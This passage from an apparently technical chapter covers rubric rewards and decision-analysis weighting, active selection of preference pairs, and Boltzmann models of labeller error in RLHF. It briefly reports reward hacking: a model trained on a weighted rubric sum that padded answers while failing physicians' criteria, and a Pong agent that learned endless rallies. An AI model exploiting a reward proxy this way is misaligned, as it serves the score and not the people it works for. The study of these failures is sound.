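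The analyst sets the weights by asking the client about trade-offs. Suppose the client is choosing between jobs that pay £40,000 to £60,000 and offer 20 to 40 days of holiday, and each score rises evenly from 0 to 1 over its range. The analyst asks what salary, with 40 days of holiday, would be exactly as good as £60,000 with 20 days. If the client says £50,000, half the salary range is worth as much to her as the whole holiday range, so salary gets a weight of two thirds and holiday one third. A job with £54,000 and 25 days then scores 0.55, and one with £48,000 and 35 days scores 0.52. With equal weights, the second job would score higher.

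Each weight depends on the range of its attribute. If every job offered between 20 and 30 days of holiday, the full range would be worth only £5,000 to this client, and the weight on holidays would fall to a fifth. Asking her how important holidays are without giving a range would therefore not produce a usable weight.

### The condition for adding

Adding the scores is valid only if the attributes satisfy additive independence, meaning that the client's choice between gambles depends on how likely each level of each attribute is on its own, not on which levels occur together.

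Truth and fluency fail this test. Suppose a false answer is worth 0 however well it reads, a true but clumsy answer is worth 0.6, and a true and fluent one is worth 1. A coin toss between a true, fluent answer and a false, clumsy one is then worth 0.5 on average, while a coin toss between a true, clumsy answer and a false, fluent one is worth 0.3. Both gambles give even chances of truth and of fluency, so a weighted sum has to value them equally, whatever its weights. It could score the two false answers equally only by giving fluency a weight of zero, which would also make the two true answers equal.

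Keeney and Raiffa's textbook also has a formula for attributes that interact:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₁₂u₁u₂

If truth is the first attribute and fluency the second, k₁ = 0.6, k₂ = 0 and k₁₂ = 0.4 reproduce all four values. The formula requires a weaker condition, utility independence, which means that the client's preferences between gambles on one attribute stay the same at every level of the other. The example is a limiting case because fluency does not matter when the answer is false.

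### From rated attributes to rubrics

Researchers building reward models first adopted this structure by collecting a separate rating for each criterion. Labellers for NVIDIA's 2023 HelpSteer dataset rated each answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model can learn to predict each rating with a separate output, known as a head. The 2024 reward model ArmoRM predicted 19 such ratings and used a small extra network to set their weights for each prompt.

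These attributes were the same for every prompt, whereas a rubric can include criteria that matter only to one question. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to educational measurement, where examiners write down what earns marks. They distinguish rubrics that grade broad dimensions from those that break quality into yes-or-no checks.

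Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, built rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. GPT-4o-mini then used the rubrics to score a 7-billion-parameter model's answers during training. In one version, it checked each criterion separately, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met, with weights of 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the other, it read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

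The single mark worked best. It improved results over those from a judge that rated answers without a rubric, by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also marked the HealthBench answers, so some of the larger gain may reflect that model's scoring biases.

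Part of the gain came from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment, training on ratings without a rubric gave a HealthBench score of 23.9 per cent, which rose to 31.7 when the judge was shown a reference answer. Training with rubrics gave 32.0 per cent when the rubrics were written without reference answers and 35.9 when they were written from them.

In one of the published examples, a doctor must decide how much bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria (one is recommending a safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that total 5.3. Under the weighted sum, an answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion scores 4.3 out of 5.3, or 81 per cent. An answer with the right dose that omits the step-by-step arithmetic and an optional remark gets the same score. *Rubric Rewards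 from Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that different patterns of met criteria can earn the same total, and proposes estimating quality from the pattern instead.

### Testing the weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a direct test of adding up a judge's verdicts on separate criteria. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, keeping the criteria fixed while changing how they combined the verdicts. They scored answers for coverage, using detailed criteria like those used in training, and for appropriateness, using separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

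| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups in which every criterion must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten with conditions for failure | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. An AI judge scored the answers, but it agreed with individual physicians almost as closely as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on the same measure).

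As the example of truth and fluency would suggest, changing the weights did not help. Replacing the sum recovered up to 10.8 of the 28 points lost, so adding the scores explains a substantial part of the loss but not most of it. The results also varied by subject. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, and in writing, the weighted sum improved appropriateness by 16 points.

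Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, deal with criteria that depend on one another. Credit for using evidence, for instance, should shrink if the facts are wrong. In their method, a criterion whose strong prerequisite fails keeps only 20 per cent of its credit. If the judge thinks the prerequisite holds with probability p₁ and the dependent criterion with probability p₂, the dependent criterion contributes

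w · p₂ · (0.2 + 0.8·p₁) = 0.2w·p₂ + 0.8w·p₁p₂

The last term multiplies two scores, as in Keeney and Raiffa's formula for interacting attributes. Training with this reward raised the average score on three benchmarks from 66.4 to 72.6 for one model and from 66.6 to 73.9 for another.

Removing all the dependent credit whenever a prerequisite failed scored 64.0, compared with 64.1 for the plain sum. Lv and colleagues attribute this to unreliable judging, because one mistaken verdict can cancel deserved credit. The groups in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* were also strict, but a version that gave partial credit within each group did about as well. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting criteria interact, and strictness is not essential.

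### Where the weights come from

A decision analyst gets the weights for the criteria from the person who has to live with the decision. Rubric weights may come from the rubric's designers, preference data, correlations between criteria or adjustments during training, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Language models often do the designers' work. For *Focal Reward* (2026), for example, GPT-4o assigned an importance weight to every criterion before training.

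Assigned weights imply trade-offs that nobody has agreed to. In Gunjal and colleagues' scheme, two important criteria outweigh one essential criterion, and so do four optional ones. Asking a doctor or a patient about these trade-offs would probably have exposed the problem. The importance labels also added little in practice, as the HealthBench score was 38.8 per cent without them and 37.2 per cent with the full rubric.

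The problem of ranges arises again when the judge gives graded scores. Suppose a judge's score rises by 20 points when an answer meets a clear criterion but by only 5 when it meets a vague one. With equal weights, the clear criterion has four times the influence. Fan and colleagues used the correct verdicts to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same average effect. On one dataset, the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, partly because stretching the scores of a vague criterion also magnifies the judge's errors on it. This is less of a problem for Keeney and Raiffa's method because their clients could give consistent scores.

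In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) weight criteria using the analytic hierarchy process, a decision-analysis method Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. They ask a language model which criterion in each pair matters more and compute weights from its answers. Saaty's method also includes a check for contradictory comparisons, and the model has to reconsider its answers if they are too inconsistent. Yang and colleagues report that, on six benchmarks, scores using these weights agreed with preference labels better than equally weighted scores did.

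Their example is a question about the capital of France, where a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing outscores a plain correct one. If correctness counts three times as much as each of the other two criteria, the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. With four minor criteria instead of two, the wrong answer wins again, by 4/7 to 3/7. Better weights make such errors less common, but when the scores are added together, enough minor merits can still outweigh a factual error.

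Fitting the weights to people's overall choices comes closer to elicitation, although it infers the trade-offs instead of asking about them. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports that numerical weights fitted to labelled examples predicted held-out labels 1.75 to 2.80 percentage points better than a written rubric using the same six attributes. But the labels have to come from the people whose priorities the weights are meant to describe. In the experiments of *From Constitutions to Control*, the model being trained ranked the answers itself, so the fitted weights described that model's priorities.

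### Leaving the trade-offs to the judge

Defenders of rubrics can reply that fixed weights are unnecessary because a capable judge can weigh each criterion in context. In an emergency, for example, a judge can give the referral more weight than the tone, an adjustment that no fixed list of weights would capture. The evidence above partly supports this reply. A single overall mark did better than the weighted sum for Gunjal and colleagues, and in medicine it recovered as much appropriateness as the specially designed groups.

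In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) examine what judges do when a rubric does not specify how to trade off its criteria. In their example, someone asks how to get to a university campus. One answer gives two options with costs, and the other briefly recommends one. The rubric does not set the weights, and either answer can win by 0.70 to 0.30 depending on which are chosen.

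Researchers gave six open-weight judge models the exact result on each of five criteria and told them to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The judges followed the rule whenever the criteria agreed. When the criteria conflicted, the judges still named a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of 1,345 cases. Of these choices, 577 stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and all 577 favoured the answer that won on more criteria. The judges in effect gave the criteria equal weight, which the instructions explicitly prohibited.

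Judges with reasoning switched on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements, so better models largely solve the problem of following instructions, but they cannot supply a preference that nobody has stated. GPT-6.1-sol compared full answers under rubrics that did not state how to trade off the criteria, and in 29.8 per cent of 400 conflicts it named a winner without disclosing the assumption behind its choice. A developer who relies on such a judge adopts its priorities without being able to inspect them.

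People also disagree about the scores themselves. Pan and colleagues applied the same strict rule to human ratings. The rule contradicted a person's overall verdict in 0.6 per cent of cases when they used that person's own ratings of each criterion, and in 28.8 per cent when they used the average of other people's ratings. The first figure may be low partly because people wanted to appear consistent, but the gap suggests that a judge could weight the criteria correctly and still reach the wrong verdict for a particular user.

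### Links to decision analysis

*Rubrics as Rewards* and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cite no work on decision analysis. Lv and colleagues credit research on probabilistic graphical models for their treatment of dependent criteria, but do not cite Keeney and Raiffa. The weighted rubric reward therefore counts as a reinvention of an idea from decision analysis, although it can be traced to educational marking schemes.

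Other researchers have since connected scoring by separate criteria to earlier work on multi-criteria decisions. Yang and colleagues cite Saaty, as does *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026). Pan and colleagues adopt a principle from a 2008 paper in that field, that a verdict is justified only if every permitted set of weights gives the same winner.

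The published training recipes discussed so far leave out two parts of the older method, which asked the people affected about trade-offs and tested whether the criteria were independent enough for their scores to be added. The judge for NVIDIA's alignment teacher, for example, averages its rubric scores. Asking trade-off questions for tens of thousands of prompts would be expensive, which may explain why developers leave them out. Testing for independence would cost much less. A developer could show a few experts an answer that meets every criterion except the most important one, and ask whether any number of smaller merits could make up for the failure.

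## Choosing which comparisons to collect

Answering questions about preferences takes time, and some questions are more useful to ask than others. The elicitation programs of around 2000 calculated which question to ask next and when to stop. Christiano and colleagues used a simplified version of this idea in 2017, but language-model developers mostly collected comparisons without calculating which would be most useful. Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether that calculation would have helped much.

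### The value of a question

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, noted that a fully rational decision requires complete knowledge of the affected person's utility function, but that there are often too many possible outcomes to ask about each one. Their program therefore asked only the questions that would help most with the decision at hand.

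Suppose option X is worth either 10 or 0 to a client, with equal chances, and option Y is certainly worth 4. Without asking the client a question, the analyst should choose X, which is worth 5 on average. If a question would reveal X's value, the analyst can choose X when it is worth 10 and Y when X is worth 0, for an average of 7. The question therefore adds 2 on average, and the analyst should ask it if that gain outweighs the time and trouble of asking.

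Uncertainty alone does not make a question valuable. If Y were worth nothing, the analyst would choose X whatever the client said, so the question would have no value even though X would be as uncertain as before.

A question is also worth less when the answer is unreliable. If the client's answer is right 80 per cent of the time, the question is worth 1 instead of 2. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, the question is worth nothing, because X is still worth 4 on average after a discouraging answer, the same as Y. But two independent answers of this quality are together worth 0.24, because two discouraging answers would justify switching to Y. An analyst who considered one question at a time would miss this gain, because the first question is worth nothing on its own.

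Craig Boutilier's 2002 paper, *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, deals with such sequences by treating elicitation as planning under uncertainty. At each step, the program either asks another question or makes the decision. It can ignore preferences about outcomes that cannot occur and information that is not worth the effort of obtaining. Chajewska and colleagues used a simpler stopping rule, under which the program makes a recommendation once the expected loss from a wrong choice falls below a threshold. In the example, choosing X immediately loses nothing half the time and 4 the other half, so the expected loss is 2.

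### Minimax regret

These calculations need probabilities, which the analyst may not have. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, used worst cases instead. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out to be than the best option. Their programs calculated the largest regret each option could have and recommended the option where it was smallest.

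Suppose the analyst knows that Y is worth 4, but knows only that X is worth between 0 and 10. Choosing X could lose at most 4 compared with Y, and choosing Y could lose at most 6 compared with X, so the analyst recommends X. To narrow the range, the analyst can ask whether the client would prefer X to a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth 0. If she prefers X, it is worth at least 6 and is the better choice. If she prefers the gamble, X is worth at most 6, so choosing Y can lose at most 2. Either answer reduces the largest possible loss, or regret, from 4 to 2 or less. If the chance of winning were 40 per cent instead, the gamble would be worth exactly as much as Y, and her answer would show whether X or Y is better.

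Wang and Boutilier compared several ways of choosing such gambles to reduce regret with as few questions as possible. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues extended the approach to products that a buyer configures from compatible parts. Several of their methods needed few questions and ran fast enough for live use.

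### Disagreement between reward models

Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they would ideally choose comparisons by their expected value of information, but they left that to future work and used a simpler method. They trained three reward predictors on different random resamples of the data, generated ten times as many pairs of video clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most.

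Suppose the three predictors give the first clip a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of winning in one pair, and a 50 per cent chance each in another. The average is 50 per cent for both pairs, but only an answer about the first would improve the predictors much, because their estimates for the second already agree. However, disagreement measures only what the predictors have yet to learn and, unlike the value of information, does not account for whether the answer would change what the program does.

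The researchers tested the rule against random selection, using 700 simulated labels for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. In some tasks, choosing by disagreement made performance worse. They called the rule a crude approximation but had little financial reason to improve it. A day of computing for an Atari game cost about $25, and 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the American minimum wage. Since computing already cost almost as much as labelling, they saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of labels further.

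Later results on control tasks are mixed. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) found that disagreement between reward models worked better than the other selection methods they tried on recorded robot behaviour. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) report only a modest gain from a different active method. They sample pairs at random, which they describe as standard practice.

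### How developers obtain their pairs

Most of the answers that InstructGPT's labellers ranked came from models that had only been through supervised fine-tuning, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. For Anthropic's 2022 assistant, crowd workers chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies at each turn. Anthropic updated its models about once a week and collected more comparisons on the new versions.

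For Llama 2, Meta's labellers wrote their own prompts and compared answers from two versions of the model. Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches and used each new version of the chatbot to write the answers for later batches. The Llama 3 recipe had six rounds and also drew the two answers from different models. Meta made the prompts harder as the model improved and concentrated on its weak areas. This was a way to select informative comparisons, but people chose the topics and no program estimated the value of a particular pair.

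UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset, replaced the human labellers with an AI judge. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. For each prompt, the developers drew four answers at random from those written by a pool of language models, and the judge scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three became the rejected one. The developers of the open assistants Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 used data made in a similar way.

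The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 did not use a judge. They took the chosen answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model of the same family. In one case, the models had 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. This method relies on the "delta learning hypothesis", which holds that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than how good either one is.

None of these recipes involves estimating how much a reward model would learn from a label before collecting it. Value-of-information elicitation, minimax-regret elicitation and selection by disagreement therefore count as dropped, although researchers still work on all three.

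### Fresh answers and informative pairs

Anthropic and Meta did keep another part of the 2017 method, collecting comparisons on answers from recent versions of the language model. These comparisons keep the reward model accurate on the kind of text the language model currently writes. Selecting informative pairs, meaning the pairs of answers whose comparison should help most, is a separate practice, and developers can do either without the other.

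Fresh data mattered more in the 2017 experiments. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward predictor captured only part of the goal, and the program learned strange behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. Even so, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) describes most RLHF implementations as offline, meaning that developers collect the comparisons once, from models that do not change during collection.

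Li and Yan also prove that fresh answers can produce uninformative comparisons. They examine a method that encourages the language model to write answers whose quality is uncertain relative to a reference answer, then compares two of the model's own answers. Suppose there are three answers, worth 1, 0 and 0, and the reference is the good one. If the model has not yet tried the good answer, it will favour the two poor ones because their quality relative to the reference is uncertain, but comparing them with each other does not reduce that uncertainty. With at least 16 per cent probability, the model stays far from the best result for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward divided by β. If that ratio is 10, this lasts about 11,000 rounds.

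Comparing every new answer with one from the starting model does not reliably solve the problem, because if the starting model is poor, the new answer nearly always wins and the label adds little information. Li and Yan propose comparing answers from successive versions of the model instead, which resembles Meta's practice of drawing answers from different versions. Their proofs cover a small fixed set of answers, so they do not show how often language-model developers run into this problem.

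### The experiments of 2026

Four groups tested rules for choosing comparisons on language models in 2026 and reached different conclusions. Oh, Lee and colleagues found no consistent advantage over choosing pairs at random (*Random Is Hard to Beat*). Melikidze and colleagues matched or beat ordinary datasets with a sixth as many pairs. Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard method that used 200,000 (*Efficient Exploration at Scale*). Zhao and Jun reported consistent gains in training a small reward model (*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*).

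| Experiment | Answers to choose from | Pairs selected | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Fresh, from the model in training | Uncertain prompts, then large predicted gaps | AI judges |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Fixed, from 30 other models | Several rules, the best of which sought large gaps | AI judge |
| Asghari and colleagues | Fresh, from the model in training | Greatest disagreement between predictors | Simulated people |
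| Zhao and Jun | Existing pairs in a dataset | Pairs whose winner is least clear | People, collected earlier |

These researchers defined an informative pair differently. Suppose a reward model predicts scores of 3 for answer A, 2.8 for B and 0 for C, each with a margin of error of 0.5, and 1.5 for D, with a margin of 1.5. A method designed to find the best answer would compare A with B. A method that picks the pair with the least certain win rate would compare B with D, because B's chance of winning could be anywhere from 33 to 96 per cent. A method that picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in scores would compare A with C.

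Zhao and Jun's rule would also compare A with B, but because their order is most in doubt. It subtracts the predicted gap from the combined margin of error and selects the pair with the largest result. They show in theory that this can save labels. Suppose a reward model has to learn 100 unrelated preferences, of which 99 are clear and one is nearly a tie, with a score gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method that reduces uncertainty evenly needs about 10,000 labels. Theirs needs about 200 because it stops collecting labels for the clear preferences.

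#### Large gaps in quality

Melikidze and colleagues compared the different kinds of rule directly. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they had answers from 30 models and used an ensemble of small reward predictors to select two. An AI judge scored both answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The researchers used the resulting pairs to train a reward model and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. The table gives the gains over the starting model in points out of 100. The language model's gains are averages over four benchmarks.

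| How they chose the pair | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback's rule | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Least certain win rate | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst of 30, as scored by the judge | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large model against small model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The methods designed to find the best answer came from research on duelling bandits. They found good answers, but a pair of good answers gave the language model little to learn from. Choosing pairs with the least certain win rate also produced a worse language model than random selection. When the methods chose pairs with large gaps between the answers, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better language model than 60,000 random ones. The reduction was smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match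 the original dataset.

A large gap is nearly the opposite of what the early researchers meant by an informative question. If a reward model is 95 per cent sure which answer will win, the label provides only 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with one bit when both answers are equally likely to win. The language model still benefits because it learns from the text of a good answer and a bad one, even when the label is easy to guess. The last row of the table supports this explanation, since pairing a large model with a small one required no labels yet gave the highest average for the language model. The sixfold saving is therefore mostly evidence that clearer training examples help, and only weak evidence that asking people better questions does.

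#### Random pairs from the current model

Oh and colleagues also selected pairs with large reward gaps, but gained little. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by DPO on fresh answers. They first chose the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by DPO. With GPT-5-mini as the judge on harmlessness, random selection did better for all three models tested. For Qwen3-1.7B, the win rate against the starting model was 85 per cent after training on random pairs and 66 per cent after training on selected pairs. With the reward model Skywork as the judge, the two methods were within five points of each other.

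Selection also lengthened each cycle of collecting pairs and updating the model from 9 seconds to 181, because it involved generating and scoring more answers.

The main exception was Gemma-2B, a model prone to collapse during training. With two of the judges, random selection reduced its average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 10 and 12 points, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The three runs behind these averages differed widely, because random selection failed badly in only some of them. Active selection therefore seems to have prevented occasional severe failures, which could make it worthwhile when training a fragile model.

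The choice of candidates may explain why large gaps helped in one experiment but not the other. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's. Oh and colleagues chose among answers from a single small model, which probably differed less in quality. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection method, so their results do not rule out other methods.

#### The DeepMind result

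Asghari and colleagues used almost the same rule as Christiano and colleagues had in 2017, with 100 predictors instead of three. For each prompt, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters wrote 16 answers, and the program selected the pair on which the predictors disagreed most. For a prompt to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative, the rule selected the answers "positive" and "Neutral". The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", which mean the same thing.

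Choosing pairs was only one of several changes behind the tenfold saving. The researchers compared four procedures:

- **Offline:** collect every comparison on the starting model's answers, then train.
- **Periodic:** train a new model after every 25,600 comparisons and use it to write the next answers.
- **Online:** update the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, choosing two of the 16 answers at random.
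- **Online with selection:** do the same, but choose the pair by disagreement.

The tenfold figure compares the offline procedure with online training that includes selection, so it combines the benefits of fresh answers, frequent updates and better pairs. The online procedures also needed a small positive constant in the training signal, without which performance collapsed partway through. Comparing the two online procedures is the fairest test of selection. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and selection each save a great deal of data, but they show the difference only as curves on a chart and do not quantify either contribution.

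The paper's most striking claim, a thousandfold reduction in the comparisons needed, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted curves to the win rates and extended them until a million comparisons with the new method matched a billion with the offline one. A billion is 5,000 times as many as they collected, so a small error in the fitted curves would greatly change the estimate.

#### Artificial labels

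The DeepMind researchers simulated human labellers with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human preferences. The model scored both answers, and the simulator chose between them at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley-Terry formula. The labels therefore followed exactly the formula that the predictors assumed, and they reflected a single set of preferences. Real labellers get tired and disagree with one another, so disagreement between predictors may be a worse guide to which of their labels would be most informative. The researchers also used the same simulator to measure the final win rates. This matters because a high win rate can be misleading. Some of Oh and colleagues' models won over 90 per cent of comparisons according to a weak judge but lost accuracy on other tests.

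Zhao and Jun used human judgements from Anthropic's early dataset. Their program chose which labels to reveal, 50 at a time, and trained a simple reward model on top of a frozen language model. On average over 50 runs, this reward model predicted held-out labels more accurately than those trained on labels chosen at random or by four other methods. But people had already labelled all the pairs, so the experiment did not test whether they would label the selected pairs reliably. This is a particular concern for this method because it favours close calls, on which people are least consistent.

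### Why developers stopped selecting pairs

The value of a question is much harder to calculate for a language model than for a single decision. In the example of X and Y, the analyst compares two averages. To find the exact value of a comparison in RLHF, a developer would have to train the language model once for each possible answer and measure the difference, then repeat this for every candidate pair. Every practical method uses a substitute, such as disagreement or the size of the gap. The 2026 experiments show that these substitutes can do worse than chance.

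Batch labelling also makes it harder to select comparisons. A person using one of the early programs answered each question before the program chose the next, whereas labelling companies deliver thousands of comparisons at a time. At 64 comparisons per update, collecting 20,000 would take about 310 rounds, or six years at one round a week. Zhao and Jun worked in batches for this reason, and selection can still help when batches are small. Collecting fresh answers depends less on fast labelling. The periodic procedure in the DeepMind experiment also beat the offline one, although it changed models only after every 25,600 comparisons. This may be why Anthropic and Meta kept collecting fresh answers but did not select pairs.

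Developers also want to reuse their data, but a pair chosen to help one model may not help the next, or may not suit a different training method. In the experiment by Melikidze and colleagues, pairing a large model with a small one worked best for DPO, but it produced the worst reward model and worked much less well with two alternatives to DPO. Random pairs were more versatile, provided there were enough of them. Selection can also invalidate the usual estimates of error. To keep its guarantee of accuracy, one of Zhao and Jun's algorithms has to collect a second answer to every question it selected, because the earlier answers influenced the selection.

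Cheap AI labels make selection less worthwhile now, but they cannot explain why developers originally abandoned it, because InstructGPT's developers were still paying people for comparisons. Reducing a dataset from 60,000 pairs to 10,000 would save $50,000 with human labels at a dollar each, but less than $500 at Lambert's estimate of under a cent for an AI judgement. Selection can also require more computing at the outset, as Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge of their method, which generated 30 answers to every prompt so that there were pairs to choose from.

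Whether selection is worth its cost also depends on whether humans or an AI judge the comparisons. The extra 172 seconds per cycle that Oh and colleagues measured would cost about 14 cents on a processor rented for $3 an hour. That is a lot to spend on improving an AI judgement, but little compared with the price of even one human comparison.

Oh and colleagues' explanation is that modern language models know so much from their initial training that almost any pair of fresh answers is good enough to learn from. Their results with Gemma-2B fit this explanation, because selection helped most where the model was fragile. The DeepMind result counts against it, because a 9-billion-parameter model gained a great deal from a method that included selection. Until someone reports how much of that gain came from the choice of pairs, the strength of pretrained models remains a plausible but unproven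 reason for choosing at random.

Selection is easiest to justify when the labels must come from specialists, such as doctors comparing medical advice, because their time is expensive and an AI judge may not be able to replace them. None of the four experiments tested this situation by having people label pairs as the program selected them.

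## Modelling how people make mistakes

Labellers misread answers, lose concentration and have biases, so any method that learns from their choices needs an assumption about how they make mistakes. RLHF assumes that mistakes are random and become rarer as the gap in quality between two answers grows. Researchers in robotics and cognitive science have developed more detailed models of error, some of them before RLHF reached language models, but language-model developers have used very little of this work.

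### The rationality parameter

The standard assumption is the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality. It is the multinomial logit model with an added rationality parameter b. A person picks option i with probability

P(i) = exp(b·rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(b·rⱼ)

At b = 0 the person picks at random, and as b grows they come closer to always picking the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula by assuming that the person settles for good enough. The formula describes the most random way of choosing that keeps the average reward within a fixed distance of the best possible. A larger distance gives a lower b.

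With two options, a labeller picks the better one with probability σ(b·d), where b is how reliably the labeller chooses and d is the gap in reward. Only the product of b and d affects the prediction, so the probability is 88 per cent whether b is 1 and the gap is 2 or b is 2 and the gap is 1. Collecting more comparisons therefore cannot distinguish careful labellers who saw a small difference from careless ones who saw a large difference. Developers set b to 1 for this reason, and its true value is absorbed into the scale of the reward model's scores. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, leave the parameter out of most of their analysis for the same reason. They note that it becomes useful again when the loss contains another term that depends on the scale of the reward.

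DPO's β, which the developer chooses, sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model, whereas b describes the people who made the comparisons. The two still interact. In the earlier example of a dull and a good answer, training with β = 1 raised the good one's probability to 65 per cent. If the labellers' b were 0.5 instead of 1, the fitted gap would shrink from 2 to 1 and the probability would reach only 40 per cent. Halving β would bring it back to 65 per cent. A developer who tunes β by trial and error is therefore also correcting for the labellers' reliability, perhaps without realising it.

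### The 10 per cent error rate

Under the Boltzmann model, a labeller almost never gets an easy comparison wrong. Real people occasionally press the wrong button, however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed in 2017 that a labeller answers at random 10 per cent of the time:

P(1 beats 2) = 0.9·σ(d) + 0.05

The probability now stays between 5 and 95 per cent. This is the Crowd-BT formula from an earlier chapter, with every rater's reliability set to 0.95.

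The change limits how much a mislabelled pair can affect the reward model. If the model scores one answer 6 points above the other and the label says the opposite, the ordinary loss is 6.0 and its gradient is close to its maximum of 1. With the error rate included, the loss is 2.95 and the gradient about 0.04, so the label hardly changes the model's scores. Unlike b, this error rate alters the shape of the curve, so in principle developers could estimate it from data. Christiano and colleagues fixed it in advance. Later recipes such as InstructGPT left it out, along with any other correction for unreliable raters.

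### Other behaviour as evidence

Comparisons are only one kind of evidence about what someone wants. Jeon and colleagues proposed treating many kinds of behaviour as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody listed the options. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that the person preferred it standing still to what it was about to do. An instruction such as "Do not go into the water" is a choice among possible sentences. A robot could comply by standing still, but someone who wanted that would probably have said so.

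To use the framework, a designer has to specify the options and what each one means for the robot's behaviour. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of each choice. When the options are implicit, the designer may list the wrong ones. For instance, a chatbot user who stops an answer halfway through may have disliked it or may already have found what they needed.

When a system combines several types of behaviour, each type gets its own b. Doubling every b and halving all the rewards still leaves the predictions unchanged, but the ratios between the b's now affect them. If people are three times as reliable when they press the off switch as when they compare two video clips, the system can learn this from data of both types. Standard RLHF makes no use of this because it fits the reward model to comparisons alone, so it has no other type of data to measure the labellers' reliability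 against.

Jeon and colleagues also let a program choose which type of feedback to request. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were most informative at the start and comparisons later. RLHF developers collect the two in the same order, although they settled on it in a different way.

### Regret

The Boltzmann model has to specify what quantity people try to maximise. Christiano and colleagues modelled comparisons between clips of behaviour by assuming that this quantity was the total reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues point out that this ignores the situations in which each clip begins and ends. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before it crashes, and another shows a car scraping a wall as it escapes a crash. The first clip contains more reward, but most people would prefer the second.

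They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − ( total reward + V(end) )

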